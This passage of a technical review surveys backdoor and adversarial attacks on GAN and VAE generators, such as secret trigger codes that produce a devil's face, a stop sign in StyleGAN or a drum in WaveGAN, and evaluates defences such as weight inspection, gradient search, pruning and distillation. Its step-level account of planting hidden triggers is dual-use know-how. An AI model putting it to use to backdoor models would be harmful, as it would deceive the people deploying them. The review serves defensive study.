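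ReD and ReX reproduced the devil at all three placements, with a target distortion never above 0.41, but ReD disturbed ordinary pictures more in doing so. On CIFAR-10, moving the trigger from a random code to the zero vector raised ReD's expected distortion from 1.3 to 5.9 and its FID from 51.5 to 56.0. ReX's results hardly changed at the zero vector. The vector of 100s raised ReX's expected distortion on CIFAR-10 about a hundredfold, but only to 0.3, still below ReD's 1.3 for a random trigger.

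These results favour the attacker, since all three methods work with a random code, the least conspicuous placement.

### Endless triggers and targets

Rawat and colleagues also tested whether ReD and ReX could handle infinitely many triggers instead of one. The triggers were all the codes whose first 50 numbers are zero, with the other 50 drawn from a standard normal distribution. Each was supposed to produce the same image of a devil.

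Both methods worked, but less precisely than with a single trigger. The average target distortion rose from 0.008 to 7.8 for ReD and from 0.407 to 22.7 for ReX. A distortion of 22.7 is far below the clean generator's 821, but it corresponds to a typical error of about 8% of the brightness range, which is enough to be visible. The expected distortion rose to 1.7 for ReD and 0.49 for ReX.

In a further test, the targets varied as well. Rawat and colleagues trained a separate GAN to draw colour-inverted pictures from Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small greyscale pictures of clothing, using codes of 50 numbers. They then trained the backdoored digit generator to draw an item of clothing whenever the first 50 numbers of its code were zero. The item had to match what the clothing GAN would draw from the last 50 numbers, so the attacker had an unlimited supply of targets and could choose which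 one appeared.

ReD copied the clothing better. Its pictures had an FID of 0.97 against the inverted clothing dataset, compared with 3.67 for ReX and 0.41 for the separate GAN. These values are much lower than the FIDs for digits and photographs and are only comparable with one another. But ReD changed the ordinary digits more, typically by about 7% of the brightness range. Its expected distortion was 17.3, compared with 0.86 for ReX, so neither method did well on both aims. Rawat and colleagues suggest that ReX had the harder task because its added units must learn the difference between two families of pictures.

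BAAAN achieves a similar result by a different method, with a backdoor that makes a photograph generator produce digits. Together, the two results make it unlikely that a GAN backdoor is limited to a single memorised picture. An attacker who wants a family of targets may still have to accept a less faithful or less stealthy backdoor.

### From piano to drum

Rawat and colleagues moved from pictures to sound with WaveGAN, a GAN that generates raw audio. It turns one code into 16,384 numbers, about a second of sound. Trained versions for speech, birdsong, drums and piano are freely available. They attacked a version that generates one-second excerpts in the style of Bach's piano music. The target was a one-second drum sound, which each of ten chosen triggers had to produce.

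Their first attempts had difficulty with WaveGAN's last stage, a 512-sample filter that cleans up the sound. Training signals passed through this filter poorly, much as they do through the squashing step in an image generator. They solved this by finding a signal that the filter would turn into the drum, then training the rest of the network to produce that signal. An attacker who knows the architecture can therefore get around an unintended obstacle like this one.

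Both methods produced the drum accurately, with a target distortion of 0.43 for ReD and 0.42 for ReX. Their effects on the piano were very different, with an expected distortion of 3,028.9 for ReD and 1.4 for ReX.

If the audio values run from −1 to 1, as is usual, ReD's figure means a typical change of 0.43 in each of the 16,384 numbers. Two sounds can differ this much and still sound alike, for example if one is slightly delayed, so a listener might not notice the change. But ReD's stealth loss is meant to keep the numbers themselves the same, and it failed to do so. Rawat and colleagues report no listening test and refer readers to the released code and models. The ReX attack is the convincing result for WaveGAN.

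### The stop sign in StyleGAN

StyleGAN is more than ten times as large as the DCGANs and consists of two networks. An eight-layer mapping network turns the code into the inner list. A layer with no adjustable weights then passes 18 copies of that list to the synthesis network, which generates the face.

Rawat and colleagues exploited the synthesis network's ability to draw things other than faces when it gets 18 different lists. Their attack had two stages:

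1. They searched for a set of 18 lists that made the clean synthesis network draw a stop sign, using a loss that measures how similar two pictures look. The result was recognisable, with visible flaws in the centre of the sign and at the bottom of the background.
2. They replaced the copying layer with a fully connected layer, in which every output depends on every input. Using ReX, they trained it to send the usual 18 copies for ordinary codes and the stop-sign lists for one secret code, drawn at random from the normal distribution.

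The new layer has 512 inputs and 18 × 512 = 9,216 outputs, so it adds about 4.7 million weights and makes StyleGAN approximately 18% larger. Rawat and colleagues judge this increase substantial but not large enough to arouse immediate suspicion. The synthesis network needs no retraining because it could already generate the stop sign, and the backdoor only makes an ordinary code produce it.

A single layer can perhaps do both jobs because high-dimensional random codes are nearly orthogonal to each other. If StyleGAN's internal vectors behave similarly, a response in the trigger's direction will affect other codes only slightly.

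Across 10,000 random codes, the pixel values of ordinary faces changed by just over 2% on average. Given the secret code, the altered StyleGAN drew the stop sign about as well as the first-stage search had, with the same flaws. The whole attack took less than a day on one V100 graphics processor, under a fortieth of the time needed to train StyleGAN on the same hardware.

This demonstration is the best evidence that the method works beyond small research models, but it used only one target and one trigger. Rawat and colleagues judged the stop sign by eye and gave no FID for the altered faces. An average change of 2% could be an invisible shift spread evenly across the picture or a conspicuous fault in a small part of it. If the clean synthesis network could not generate the target, the first stage would fail and a different attack would be needed.

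The experiments also didn't test whether a company's staff would install an altered generator after inspecting it, or whether an attacker could then trigger the backdoor through the company's own software. Rawat and colleagues chose the triggers, targets, λ and stopping rule, and supplied the secret code themselves. The studies show that someone who can edit a generator can hide a target in it, but they don't measure how often such an attack would succeed in practice.

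### Later work on GANs

Rawat and colleagues released notebooks and models that demonstrate the attacks on WaveGAN and StyleGAN, but no one appears to have published an independent replication of either attack as of late 2026.

Related support comes from *Protecting Intellectual Property of Generative Adversarial Networks from Ambiguity Attack* (2021), in which a different research group uses essentially the same mechanism as TrAIL to let the owner of a GAN prove that a copy is stolen. The owner trains the generator to put a watermark, such as a company logo, on its picture when it receives a trigger code. An additional loss term, weighted by λ, balances the watermark against the quality of normal pictures.

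Other work on GANs uses "backdoor" for something closer to sabotage. In *Backdoor Attack is A Devil in Federated GAN-based Medical Image Synthesis*, Jin and Li (2022) consider hospitals that train a shared GAN without showing each other their patients' images. A malicious participant adds a small mark to its own training images, which misleads the discriminator and, through it, the shared generator. A mark covering less than 0.5% of the image was enough to corrupt the model. *Backdoor Attack and Defense in Federated Generative Adversarial Network-based Medical Image Synthesis* (2022) describes the attacker's goal as producing images with no value for medical research. These attacks use no secret code and their damage appears in ordinary use, so they lack the stealth of BAAAN or ReX.

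Few papers study backdoors in GANs. *I2I Backdoor* (2024), which attacks networks that turn one image into another, cites only three works on GAN backdoors in its review of earlier research, one of them on federated GANs. Newer studies mostly concern diffusion models and often put the trigger somewhere other than the latent code. For example, *Representation Learning in Diffusion and Flow-based Model* (2026) describes one attack triggered by an almost invisible pattern in an image and another that needs no trigger because it plants a brand's logo in the training data.

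A recent exception is *VAGUEGAN* (Faisal and Jhuma, 2025), which presents its method as a stealthy backdoor for GANs. The generator takes a picture and a latent code of 128 numbers. During training, an extra network adds faint patterns to the input picture 30% of the time. To test for a backdoor, Faisal and Jhuma put a small square in the corner of the input picture and measured how much the same corner of the output changed. The average change was 0.0236 on a scale from −1 to 1, which they take as confirmation that the backdoor works.

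The test does not support that conclusion. A generator that takes an image as input will probably change its output where the input changes, whether or not it has a backdoor, and Faisal and Jhuma give no measurement for a clean generator. The square also differs from the pattern used in training, so the generator could not have learned it as a trigger. They call the method "latent-space poisoning", but the trigger is a mark on an image, and the latent code plays no part in activating it.

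## Experiments on the latent variables of autoencoders

Papers on autoencoders use "latent-space attack" just as loosely. The term can mean retraining the model, altering the encoder's input image, or altering the latent code before it reaches the decoder. Most of the experiments test inference-time attacks, not backdoors.

### A backdoor in a VAE decoder

Rawat and colleagues also tried their three attacks on the decoder of a VAE trained on MNIST. The decoder takes codes of 100 numbers. The triggers were random codes, and the target was again the devil's face. The VAE has about 195,000 parameters, less than a tenth as many as the DCGAN, so it has much less spare capacity for a hidden second task.

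ReD and ReX need no changes for a VAE, and TrAIL uses the VAE's own training loss in place of the GAN loss.

| Decoder | Target distortion | FID | Expected distortion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | – | 35.77 | 0 |
| TrAIL | 1.996 | 36.38 | – |
| ReD | 0.042 | 36.47 | 2.055 |
| ReX | 0.509 | 35.78 | 0.0001 |

The closest match to the devil that a search found among the clean decoder's outputs had a distortion of 961, so all three attacks clearly succeeded. Even TrAIL's distortion of 2.0 corresponds to a typical pixel error of 2.5% of the brightness range. FID rose by at most 2%.

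The smaller model does seem to have made it harder for ReD to leave ordinary digits unchanged. ReD's expected distortion was about 19 times as high as on the MNIST GAN, though a typical pixel still changed by less than 3% of the brightness range. ReX barely changed the ordinary digits, but it doubles the size of the internal layers, so it only partly tests whether the attack works in a small network.

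This experiment used only one VAE, one simple dataset and one target. A larger decoder would probably be no safer, since an attacker would have more parameters to work with.

### A coloured square as the trigger

The autoencoder backdoor in BAAAN has a different kind of trigger, a small square in the corner of the input image that is white for MNIST and pink for CIFAR-10 and CelebA. Salem and colleagues trained the autoencoder normally on most batches. On the rest, they added the square to every image and penalised the difference between the output and a target, rather than between the output and the input.

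The experiments used two targets. One was a fixed picture, which the autoencoder learned to return with almost no error. The other was the input with its brightness inverted, which is harder because the code must encode both the picture and the presence of the square. All figures below are mean squared errors.

| Dataset | Size of square | Added error on clean images (fixed target) | Added error on clean images (inverted target) | Error on triggered images (inverted target) |
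|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 5×5 in 28×28 | 0.00069 | 0.00050 | 0.0027 |
| CIFAR-10 | 7×7 in 32×32 | 0.00057 | 0.00087 | 0.0107 |
| CelebA | 20×20 in 128×128 | 0.00077 | 0.00042 | 0.0036 |

A good autoencoder has a tiny error to begin with, so even a tiny added error can be a sizable fraction of it. On CelebA with the inverted target, the error on clean images rose by about a sixth, to 0.0031. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, the typical pixel error rose from 5.2% to 5.6% of that range, a difference nobody would see.

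Salem and colleagues suggest that such a backdoor could get a transaction past a fraud detector. Autoencoder-based detectors usually flag any input that the autoencoder reconstructs badly, so a fixed or inverted output would cause the transaction to be flagged. To avoid detection, the attacker would need the autoencoder to reconstruct an abnormal input accurately, and the experiments did not include that target.

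The attacker never chooses or handles a latent code here. But the code is the decoder's only input, so if a backdoor returns a fixed picture, some codes must produce that picture. Training determines where those codes lie. A plain autoencoder has no sampling distribution, so ordinary random sampling can't produce them by accident.

### Steering the code through the input image

A larger body of work attacks finished VAEs by doctoring the input. Tabacof, Tavares and Valle (2016), in *Adversarial Images for Variational Autoencoders*, tried to make a VAE reconstruct a completely different picture from the one it received. Their method works like this:

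1. Choose an original image x and a target image x_t, and run the encoder on the target to get a distribution over codes.
2. Add a small distortion d to the original and run the encoder on x + d.
3. Measure how far the second distribution is from the first, and add a charge for the size of the distortion.
4. Adjust d to lower the total, keeping every pixel between black and white, and repeat.

In symbols, the attacker looks for the d that minimises

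KL(q(z | x + d) ‖ q(z | x_t)) + C‖d‖

where q(z | x) is the encoder's distribution for image x and C sets the price of distortion. KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they move apart. For one-dimensional normal distributions with centres m₁ and m₂ and spreads s₁ and s₂, it is

KL = ln(s₂/s₁) + (s₁² + (m₁ − m₂)²)/(2s₂²) − ½

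Suppose the code is a single number, and the encoder places the original at 0 and the target at 2, both with a spread of 0.5. The divergence is then (0.25 + 4)/0.5 − 0.5 = 8. Suppose also that a distortion of length 2 moves the centre by 1 without changing the spread, and that C = 1.

A distortion of length 3 moves the centre to 1.5 and reduces the divergence to 0.5, for a total of 3.5. Moving the centre to 2 removes the divergence but needs a distortion of length 4, for a total of 4. The search therefore stops at 1.5, and the decoder produces an output close but not identical to the target. If C were 4 or more, no distortion would reduce the total. In a real VAE, the divergences of the separate numbers in the code add up.

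Tabacof and colleagues tested 25 pairs of images at 100 values of C, on both MNIST and SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers. Almost invisible distortions, like those that fool image classifiers, left the reconstructions essentially unchanged. Moving the reconstruction closer to the target required a roughly proportional increase in the distortion of the input. By tuning C by hand, they could find compromises where the input still resembled the original and the output approached the target.

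Attacking the output directly did not work in these experiments. Minimising the distance between the reconstruction and the target picture only made the reconstruction blurry. The paper offers little explanation beyond noting that the code is the narrowest point of the network and so a convenient place to attack. A likely reason is that blurring easily reduces pixel error. A grey blur is often closer to the target than a sharp picture of the wrong thing, and the search can get stuck there.

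*Adversarial Examples for Generative Models* (Kos, Fischer and Song, 2017), however, describes a similar attack on the output as very successful. In its hypothetical scenario, two people save bandwidth by sending each other VAE codes instead of pictures. An attacker posts a doctored picture of a kitten, the sender encodes it, and the receiver's decoder turns the code into a request for money.

They mostly report results for a VAE-GAN, a VAE trained with an extra discriminator to produce sharper images. Their attack on the latent code minimised the Euclidean distance between codes instead of the KL divergence. On MNIST, it worked about as well as the attack on the output and took about a third of the time (236 seconds per thousand images, compared with 734) because it never runs the decoder.

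On SVHN the gap was much wider. When Kos and colleagues targeted the digit zero, about 85 of 100 reconstructions were convincing zeros if they attacked the latent code, but only about 5 were if they attacked the output. On CelebA the output attack did better. Tabacof and colleagues may therefore have been unlucky in their setup, but attacking the output is less dependable.

The distortion was visible in both groups' attacks. On MNIST, the attack on the latent code changed a typical pixel by about 10% of the brightness range. In one set of twelve SVHN examples, eleven came out as zeros, but two of the altered inputs already looked like zeros to a person.

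Gondim-Ribeiro, Tabacof and Valle (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks on Variational Autoencoders*, compared models on a common scale. For each pair of images, they ran the attack at 51 values of C and plotted the remaining distance between output and target against the distortion of the input. They scaled both axes to run from 0 to 1 and took the area under the curve. An area near 1 means the model resisted the attack, since even large distortions brought the output no nearer to the target. The areas below are averaged over three datasets and multiplied by 100.

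| Model | Attack on the code | Attack on the output |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected VAE | 25 | 27 |
| Convolutional VAE | 27 | 33 |
| DRAW, 1 step | 33 | 37 |
| DRAW, 16 steps | 95 | 47 |

DRAW is a VAE that builds an image over several steps and can focus on one patch at a time. With 16 steps it looks nearly immune to the attack on the latent code, but an attacker would switch to attacking the output, where DRAW's score is 47, still the best in the table. Gondim-Ribeiro and colleagues conclude that no attack on any of the models reproduced the target well without visibly distorting the input.

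None of these attacks needs a backdoor or creates one. An attacker could in principle use the same search to activate a backdoored decoder, by altering an image until its latent code matched the trigger. The VAE's random sampling would make this harder. With a standard deviation of 0.1 in each of 100 dimensions, the sampled code typically lands about 1 away from the encoder's mean, which may be enough to miss a narrow backdoor. Using the mean instead of a random sample, as Kos and colleagues did in their main tests, would remove this obstacle.

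### Changing the code itself

An attacker who can intercept the code between encoder and decoder doesn't need to alter the image. In *LatentPoison*, Creswell, Bharath and Sengupta (2017) looked for a single vector that would change the meaning of almost any code. Their VAE compressed each CelebA face into 200 numbers. Adding the vector to a code made an unsmiling face smile, and subtracting it removed a smile.

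The attack finds the vector by minimising a classifier's loss on the decoded picture, measured against the wrong label, plus a penalty on the vector's size. It works because a VAE's latent space is close to linear, so one direction corresponds to smiling across many different faces.

In one version of the attack, the attacker learns the vector while the VAE trains. In another, the VAE also learns to produce pictures that a classifier can label correctly. The third attacks a VAE that has already been trained normally, so it doesn't involve tampering with the training, as the word "poison" suggests.

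The attack was just as effective on the untouched VAE. It left the classifier 98% confident that a previously unsmiling face was smiling, compared with 98% and 97% for the versions that ran during training. Because the attack works without tampering with the model, *LatentPoison* provides evidence about ordinary VAEs but little about backdoors.

Access during training did help hide the attack. Tampered pictures can look suspicious because the classifier is more confident about them than about genuine ones. With the untouched VAE, this gap in confidence was 0.19 for added smiles and 0.10 for removed ones. When the VAE was trained with the classifier, the gap for removed smiles vanished.

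A receiver can also check the code for values that are unlikely under a standard normal distribution, about 99.5% of which lie between −2.807 and 2.807. Creswell and colleagues calculate that shifting one entry by 1 raises its chance of falling outside that range to 4%, and shifting it by 5 raises the chance to 98%. An attacker therefore does better to make small changes to many entries than large changes to a few.

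In *On the Adversarial Robustness of Generative Autoencoders in the Latent Space*, Lu and Chen (2023) searched for a separate change to each latent code. They tested two attacks, both limited to a fixed distance from the original code. The first looked for the code whose decoded image differed most from the original, and the second for the code whose decoded image came closest to all black. On MNIST, the strongest version of the second attack turned digits almost entirely black.

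They say the attacker needs only the decoder's outputs, but their search follows the decoder's gradients, and computing those directly requires the weights. An attacker without the weights would have to estimate the gradients by running the decoder on many trial codes.

Lu and Chen also compared VAEs with deterministic autoencoders, whose encoders return one code instead of a distribution. The deterministic models were more robust, which is a little surprising because a VAE decoder is trained on noisy codes and should tolerate small changes. But on a score based on perceived image similarity, their advantage was only 13–14% on MNIST and about 1% or less on CelebA. The code also grew from 10 numbers on MNIST to 128 on CelebA, so either the richer data or the longer code could explain the smaller advantage.

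Tabacof and colleagues had found VAEs slightly *more* resistant than deterministic autoencoders. The two results are compatible because Tabacof and colleagues attacked the input image, while Lu and Chen attacked the latent code. A model's decoder can be sensitive to changes in the code even if its encoder is robust to changes in the image.

### Making VAEs harder to attack

Willetts, Camuto and colleagues (2019) write in *Improving VAEs' Robustness to Adversarial Attack* that VAEs are vulnerable when small changes to the input image can move the code a long way, or small changes to the code can transform the output image. If the encoder adds almost no noise, the VAE can behave like a lookup table, with unrelated images at neighbouring codes.

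Their remedy is a penalty on total correlation, which measures how strongly the numbers in the code depend on one another across the whole dataset. Other researchers had introduced this penalty to make codes easier to interpret, in a model called the β-TCVAE, where β sets the penalty's weight. Willetts and colleagues use it because it makes the code distributions of different images overlap more, so neighbouring codes have to give similar pictures. However, the penalty also makes reconstructions worse.

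To recover some of that quality, they built the Seatbelt-VAE, which has several layers of latent variables. Its decoder uses every layer, so an attacker has to match them all. Applying the penalty to a simpler layered design did not help in the same way, probably because that decoder used only the bottom layer and an attacker could ignore the others.

In one example, an attacker tries to make the models reconstruct a photograph of Hugh Jackman as Anna Wintour. The standard VAE returns a face that looks much like Wintour's. The β-TCVAE returns a face that resembles neither of them, so both the attack and the reconstruction fail. The Seatbelt-VAE still reconstructs Jackman's face.

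At the heaviest penalties, the KL divergence remaining after an attack on a Seatbelt-VAE was about ten million times as large as without the penalty. This ratio overstates the improvement, because KL divides by the variance and can become enormous when the variance is small. A measure of how unlikely the target picture was, given the attacked code, only doubled.

The effect on a classifier that takes the latent codes as input is easier to interpret. Under attack, its accuracy on SVHN was 15% with a standard VAE, 46% with a β-TCVAE and 57% with a Seatbelt-VAE. On CIFAR-10 the figures were 16%, 26% and 39%. The latter two models give substantial protection, but Willetts and colleagues tested them only against attacks they knew about.

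The same penalty does not seem to protect against an attacker who has direct access to the code. Raising β from 1 to 50 lowered Lu and Chen's robustness score by about 14%. Anyone who sends VAE codes over an insecure channel would need a different defence.

Lu and Chen tried adversarial training. After each ordinary update, they attacked the current batch of codes and trained the decoder to return the correct images despite the attack. This helped against attacks about as strong as those used in training. Against much stronger ones, the retrained model did worse than the original on one of their two similarity measures. *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (2025), a survey of attacks in computer vision, mentions a related method, Latent Adversarial Defence, which uses a decision boundary to generate its examples and so is designed for classifiers.

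Stronger attacks later defeated several classifier defences that had only been shown to survive known attacks. Barrett, Camuto and colleagues (2022), in *Certifiably Robust Variational Autoencoders*, therefore set out to prove a limit that holds for every possible distortion. They force the encoder and decoder to have small Lipschitz constants, so that neither one's output can change too sharply with its input, and fix the encoder's spread in advance.

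Let a be the decoder's constant, b the constant of the encoder's centre, and ‖σ‖ the length of the vector of spreads. Then, with probability greater than p, the reconstruction changes by no more than r for any distortion shorter than

√((1 − p)(r/a)² − 4‖σ‖²) / b

With a = b = 5, ‖σ‖ = 0.1, and the values r = 8 and p = 0.5 that Barrett and colleagues use in their experiments, this comes to about 0.22. The attacks by Kos and colleagues on MNIST used distortions with an average length of about 3, though on different models. The guarantee also allows an attacker to make large changes. A change of length 8 in an MNIST image means a typical pixel change of 29% of the brightness range, and the guarantee allows even larger changes up to half the time.

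The constrained VAEs withstood larger distortions than the formula guarantees, and larger ones than standard VAEs did. Lipschitz constants between about 5 and 10 were useful. Lower values degraded the reconstructions too much, and with higher values the models were no more robust than standard VAEs.

Barrett and colleagues did not study backdoors, but their constraint would make one harder to hide because it limits how abruptly the picture can change near the trigger. With pixel brightness scaled from 0 to 1, the devil's face was at a distance of about 15 from the nearest picture that Rawat and colleagues could find in their clean VAE. With a Lipschitz constant of 5, every code within 15/5 = 3 of the trigger would therefore give an abnormal picture.

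In the 10-dimensional latent space that Barrett and colleagues used, about one in twenty random codes falls that close to a typical trigger, so a user would notice the problem almost immediately. In a 100-dimensional space, like the one Rawat and colleagues attacked, almost none do, so the limit would not expose the backdoor.

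## Experiments in finding and removing these backdoors

A company that downloads a finished generator had no control over its original training, so it can only examine the file, run the generator or retrain it. Rawat and colleagues tried all three on models they had attacked themselves, with the devil's face as the target.

### Reading the weights

A defender can inspect a model's architecture and weights without guessing the trigger or the target, but needs the model file and a good idea of what a clean model of that kind looks like. Rawat and colleagues suggest looking for parallel paths through the network, blocks of zeros in the weights, unusually large biases, more units than the task needs, and odd operations that could block the gradients other tests rely on.

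This inspection immediately exposes a computation bypass. It does little against TrAIL and ReD, because both can keep a standard architecture and produce weights that look like those of any other trained model.

In small models, the blocks of zeros that keep ReX's old and new units apart are easy to spot. In the DCGAN attacks, they make up half the weights in every layer between the first and last expanded layers, and ordinary training almost never produces exact zeros. An attacker could shuffle the units to scatter the zeros, but a program that counts zeros would still detect them.

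In StyleGAN, the attack changes only the layer that copies the inner list 18 times. With no middle layers to keep separate, the altered weights contain no blocks of zeros, and Rawat and colleagues describe their structure as normal. The change can still be detected because the genuine StyleGAN has no adjustable weights in that layer, while the altered one has 4.7 million. Comparing the file with Nvidia's design will reveal the difference, but checking only the total size may not, since published generators can differ tenfold in size.

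### Looking through a million pictures

A defender can also sample many random latent codes and look for unusual images among the outputs. Checking a million images by eye, at one second each, would take more than eleven days without a break, so a program has to pick out the suspicious ones. It can measure how close each image is to a suspected target, or how far it is from the training images or the usual clusters of output.

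Rawat and colleagues gave the defender the exact target image, a picture of a devil. They drew a million images from each generator and recorded the smallest squared distance between any of them and the target, summed over the pixels. They also reported the results of a gradient search for the target.

| Model | Attack | Closest of a million samples | Closest from gradient search |
|---|---|---|---|
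| MNIST GAN | None | 1,820.4 | 820.6 |
| MNIST GAN | BAAAN | 1,824.3 | 0.081 |
| MNIST GAN | TrAIL | 882.0 | 0.098 |
| MNIST GAN | ReD | 1,814.1 | 0.002 |
| MNIST GAN | ReX | 1,814.1 | 815.5 |
| MNIST VAE | None | 1,756.9 | 961.1 |
| MNIST VAE | TrAIL | 1,792.2 | 0.373 |
| MNIST VAE | ReD | 1,760.0 | 0.027 |
| MNIST VAE | ReX | 1,756.9 | 0.024 |
| CIFAR-10 GAN | None | 1,078.2 | 263.2 |
| CIFAR-10 GAN | BAAAN | 337.3 | 0.218 |
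| CIFAR-10 GAN | TrAIL | 857.1 | 0.511 |
| CIFAR-10 GAN | ReD | 1,069.1 | 0.002 |
| CIFAR-10 GAN | ReX | 1,078.2 | 362.5 |

For most of the backdoored models, the closest of a million generated images was about as far from the devil image as the closest one from a clean model. The exceptions were TrAIL on MNIST, and TrAIL and BAAAN on CIFAR-10.

Even in those cases, sampling did not find the backdoor's target image. TrAIL's 882 on MNIST means a typical pixel was wrong by about half the brightness range, and BAAAN's 337 on CIFAR-10 by about a sixth. A gradient search gets closer to the target than that even on a clean generator. A defender with no clean model for comparison would have little reason to be alarmed by these numbers.

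Sampling that finds nothing is also weak evidence that a model is clean. If a million random codes produce no abnormal picture, the defender can be 95% confident that fewer than about three in a million codes would produce one. But the codes affected by a backdoor can be far rarer. Rawat and colleagues still recommend extensive sampling, and it catches crude attacks such as data poisoning.

### Searching for a suspected target

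A gradient search works towards the target instead of waiting for it to appear:

1. Draw a random code, generate its picture and measure the squared distance from the suspected target.
2. Work backwards through the generator to find the small change in the code that reduces this distance fastest.
3. Make the change and repeat until the distance stops falling.
4. Start again from another random code and keep the best result.

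The defender needs the model's weights and a picture of the target, or at least some of its features. Rawat and colleagues used five starting codes per search and reported the result for whichever trigger was hardest to expose.

The search recovered the target image from every model backdoored with BAAAN, TrAIL or ReD. It sometimes found a code whose output was closer to the target than the output from the attacker's trigger. For TrAIL on CIFAR-10, the best code gave a distance of 0.51 from the target, while the triggers gave 2.26 on average. This is a little surprising, because a random starting code is usually far from the trigger and produces an ordinary picture. The attacks seem to leave weak gradients that lead the search toward the target, but their effect on the pictures is too slight to notice.

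The search failed on the two GANs attacked with ReX. On MNIST, the smallest distance it found was 815.5, almost the same as for the clean model, although the trigger gives a distance of about 0.4. Rawat and colleagues hypothesise that the separation between old and new units makes the gradients vanish, leaving the search without a useful direction. They had more success searching for codes that strongly activate the added units, but they give no score for this version, and it requires knowing which units the attacker added. The blocks of zeros would reveal those units, but a defender who has found the blocks already has a good reason to reject the file.

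The ordinary search did work for ReX on the VAE. Rawat and colleagues suggest this is because a smaller model gives the search a smoother surface to follow. That is also a hypothesis, and results from one VAE can't separate the effect of size from the other differences between a VAE and a GAN.

"The Devil is in the GAN" concludes that this kind of search seems to be the only way to detect the StyleGAN backdoor, but it reports no such search on the altered StyleGAN. ReX defeated the plain search on both smaller GANs, so this conclusion needs to be tested.

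The defender also has to search the 512-number codes that users supply, rather than the 18 inner lists. *Image2StyleGAN* (2019) reports that searching the inner lists of a clean StyleGAN trained on faces gave reasonable pictures of cats, dogs, paintings and even cars. Finding a stop sign that way therefore doesn't show that the model has a backdoor.

### When the defender has to guess

Those experiments searched using the attacker's exact picture. A real defender might only suspect "a stop sign" or "something offensive", and the search's success depends heavily on how close that guess is.

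In the CIFAR-10 GANs, with brightness on a scale from 0 to 1, the mean squared error was below 0.00005 when the search succeeded and about 0.02 for the clean model, so the two are easy to tell apart. But if the defender's picture differs from the attacker's by 10% of the brightness range at a typical pixel, a search that reproduces the attacker's picture exactly has an error of 0.01, about half the clean model's.

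Clean generators can match unrelated pictures about that well. In *Adversarial Out-domain Examples for Generative Models*, Pasquini, Mingione and Bernaschi (2019) searched clean DCGANs for codes that would reproduce 128 pictures from other datasets, including shoes, faces and handwritten characters. On a CIFAR-10 generator, the average error was 0.011 with codes of 100 numbers and 0.004 with codes of 512. All the codes they found for these generators passed a statistical test for normally distributed numbers, so inspecting the codes wouldn't have shown anything unusual.

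If the guess is imperfect, the score alone may not distinguish a backdoor from a flexible clean generator, so someone has to look at the picture the search returns. A sharp, complete image of the devil is much more suspicious than a blurred approximation, especially if the generator was trained on a narrow set of images. Pasquini and colleagues could not get good matches from generators trained on digits with coloured backgrounds, or from some GANs with a different architecture.

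Rawat and colleagues propose a search that doesn't require knowing the target, in which the defender looks for latent codes that produce images far from average training images or from the generator's usual output. They don't report testing it. The search would probably raise many false alarms, because clean generators also produce odd images. It would also miss a target that looks normal.

*Diff-Cleanse* (2024), a defence for diffusion models, avoids guessing the target by looking for triggers that make a model's outputs unusually similar. This doesn't help find a single GAN trigger, because a basic GAN always produces the same picture from a given latent code. When partners train a GAN together, they can use FedDetect, a method from *Backdoor Attack and Defense in Federated Generative Adversarial Network-based Medical Image Synthesis*, to identify malicious participants by the pattern of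 their training losses. A company that receives only the finished file doesn't have those losses.

Some backdoors may also be impossible to find with any practical test. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim et al., 2022) proves that, for certain simple kinds of classifier, an attacker can plant a backdoor that no efficient program can detect, even with access to all the weights and training data. The proof rests on standard cryptographic assumptions and does not cover GANs or VAEs, but it is a reason not to treat a passed inspection as proof that a model has no backdoor.

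### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A defender who can't find a backdoor may still be able to damage it. Pruning switches off units that are barely active on ordinary codes, in the hope that the backdoor depends on them. Rawat and colleagues adapted a pruning method designed for classifiers and tried it on the MNIST GANs. They ran 10,000 random codes, ranked the outputs of the first dense layer by average activity and switched off the least active first.

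With half of the units switched off, ordinary digits changed little, and the triggers for TrAIL, ReD and ReX no longer produced a faithful image of the devil. ReX's trigger produced a digit instead, while those for TrAIL and ReD produced a distorted picture. BAAAN's backdoor survived almost unchanged, possibly because that generator had more units than it needed. Rawat and colleagues call the test preliminary. They could check the result because they knew the triggers, but a company would have no direct way to tell whether the backdoor had survived, as BAAAN's did.

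Another option is distillation, which trains a new generator to copy the suspect one on random codes. The new generator is never trained on the trigger, so it has little chance to learn the target. In a test on the same four attacks, its output for the trigger was a distance of about 2,300 from the devil for ReD and ReX, 1,418 for BAAAN and 980 for TrAIL. The last two are closer than any of the million pictures from the clean generator, so some trace of the devil may have carried over.

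The copies also changed ordinary digits by about 6% to 9% of the brightness range at a typical pixel. For ReD, removing the backdoor introduced about 160 times as much squared error as planting it. Rawat and colleagues doubt that distillation is practical for StyleGAN. Its 26 million weights are few by today's standards, so the larger uncertainty is whether a pixel-by-pixel comparison would preserve the quality of its faces.

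They also propose to continue training the suspect generator on ordinary codes until it forgets the backdoor, but they did not test this. Taken literally, this training would change nothing if the goal is for the generator to reproduce its own current pictures, because the error is zero from the start. The defender would need real images or would have to disturb the weights first, for instance by pruning.

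Even training on real images may leave a backdoor in place. The GAN watermark in *Protecting Intellectual Property of Generative Adversarial Networks from Ambiguity Attack* works like a TrAIL backdoor. Its trigger sets five of the latent code's 128 numbers to −10. Further training on the original dataset, without the watermark loss, lowered the watermark's similarity score only from 0.97 to 0.96, while the FID of ordinary pictures worsened from 26.5 to 30.5. Adding a second watermark by the same method cut the score to 0.49 but raised the FID to 35.7.

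Random latent codes almost never contain five entries of −10, so ordinary training has no chance to correct the generator's output for codes that do. A trigger that resembles a typical code might be easier to train away. Watermarks that appear in every picture are also easier to remove, because training on clean images can correct them directly. *PTW* (2023) reports that an attacker with only 200 images could remove such watermarks from StyleGAN-type generators with negligible loss of quality. For classifiers, Goldwasser and colleagues proved that one of their backdoors persists through further gradient training.

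### Securing the random numbers

A company that can't rule out a backdoor can make it harder to trigger by drawing its own latent codes from a source that the supplier neither provided nor can predict. The usual tools are a poor choice for this. According to *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards*, PyTorch uses a generator called Philox, whose designers deliberately weakened its cipher to make it faster. The operating system's cryptographic generator is a better source.

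Checking the model file would not reveal the attack in *DiffusionHijack*, because the attack left the file identical to the official release. Only noise from an independent source removed the effect.

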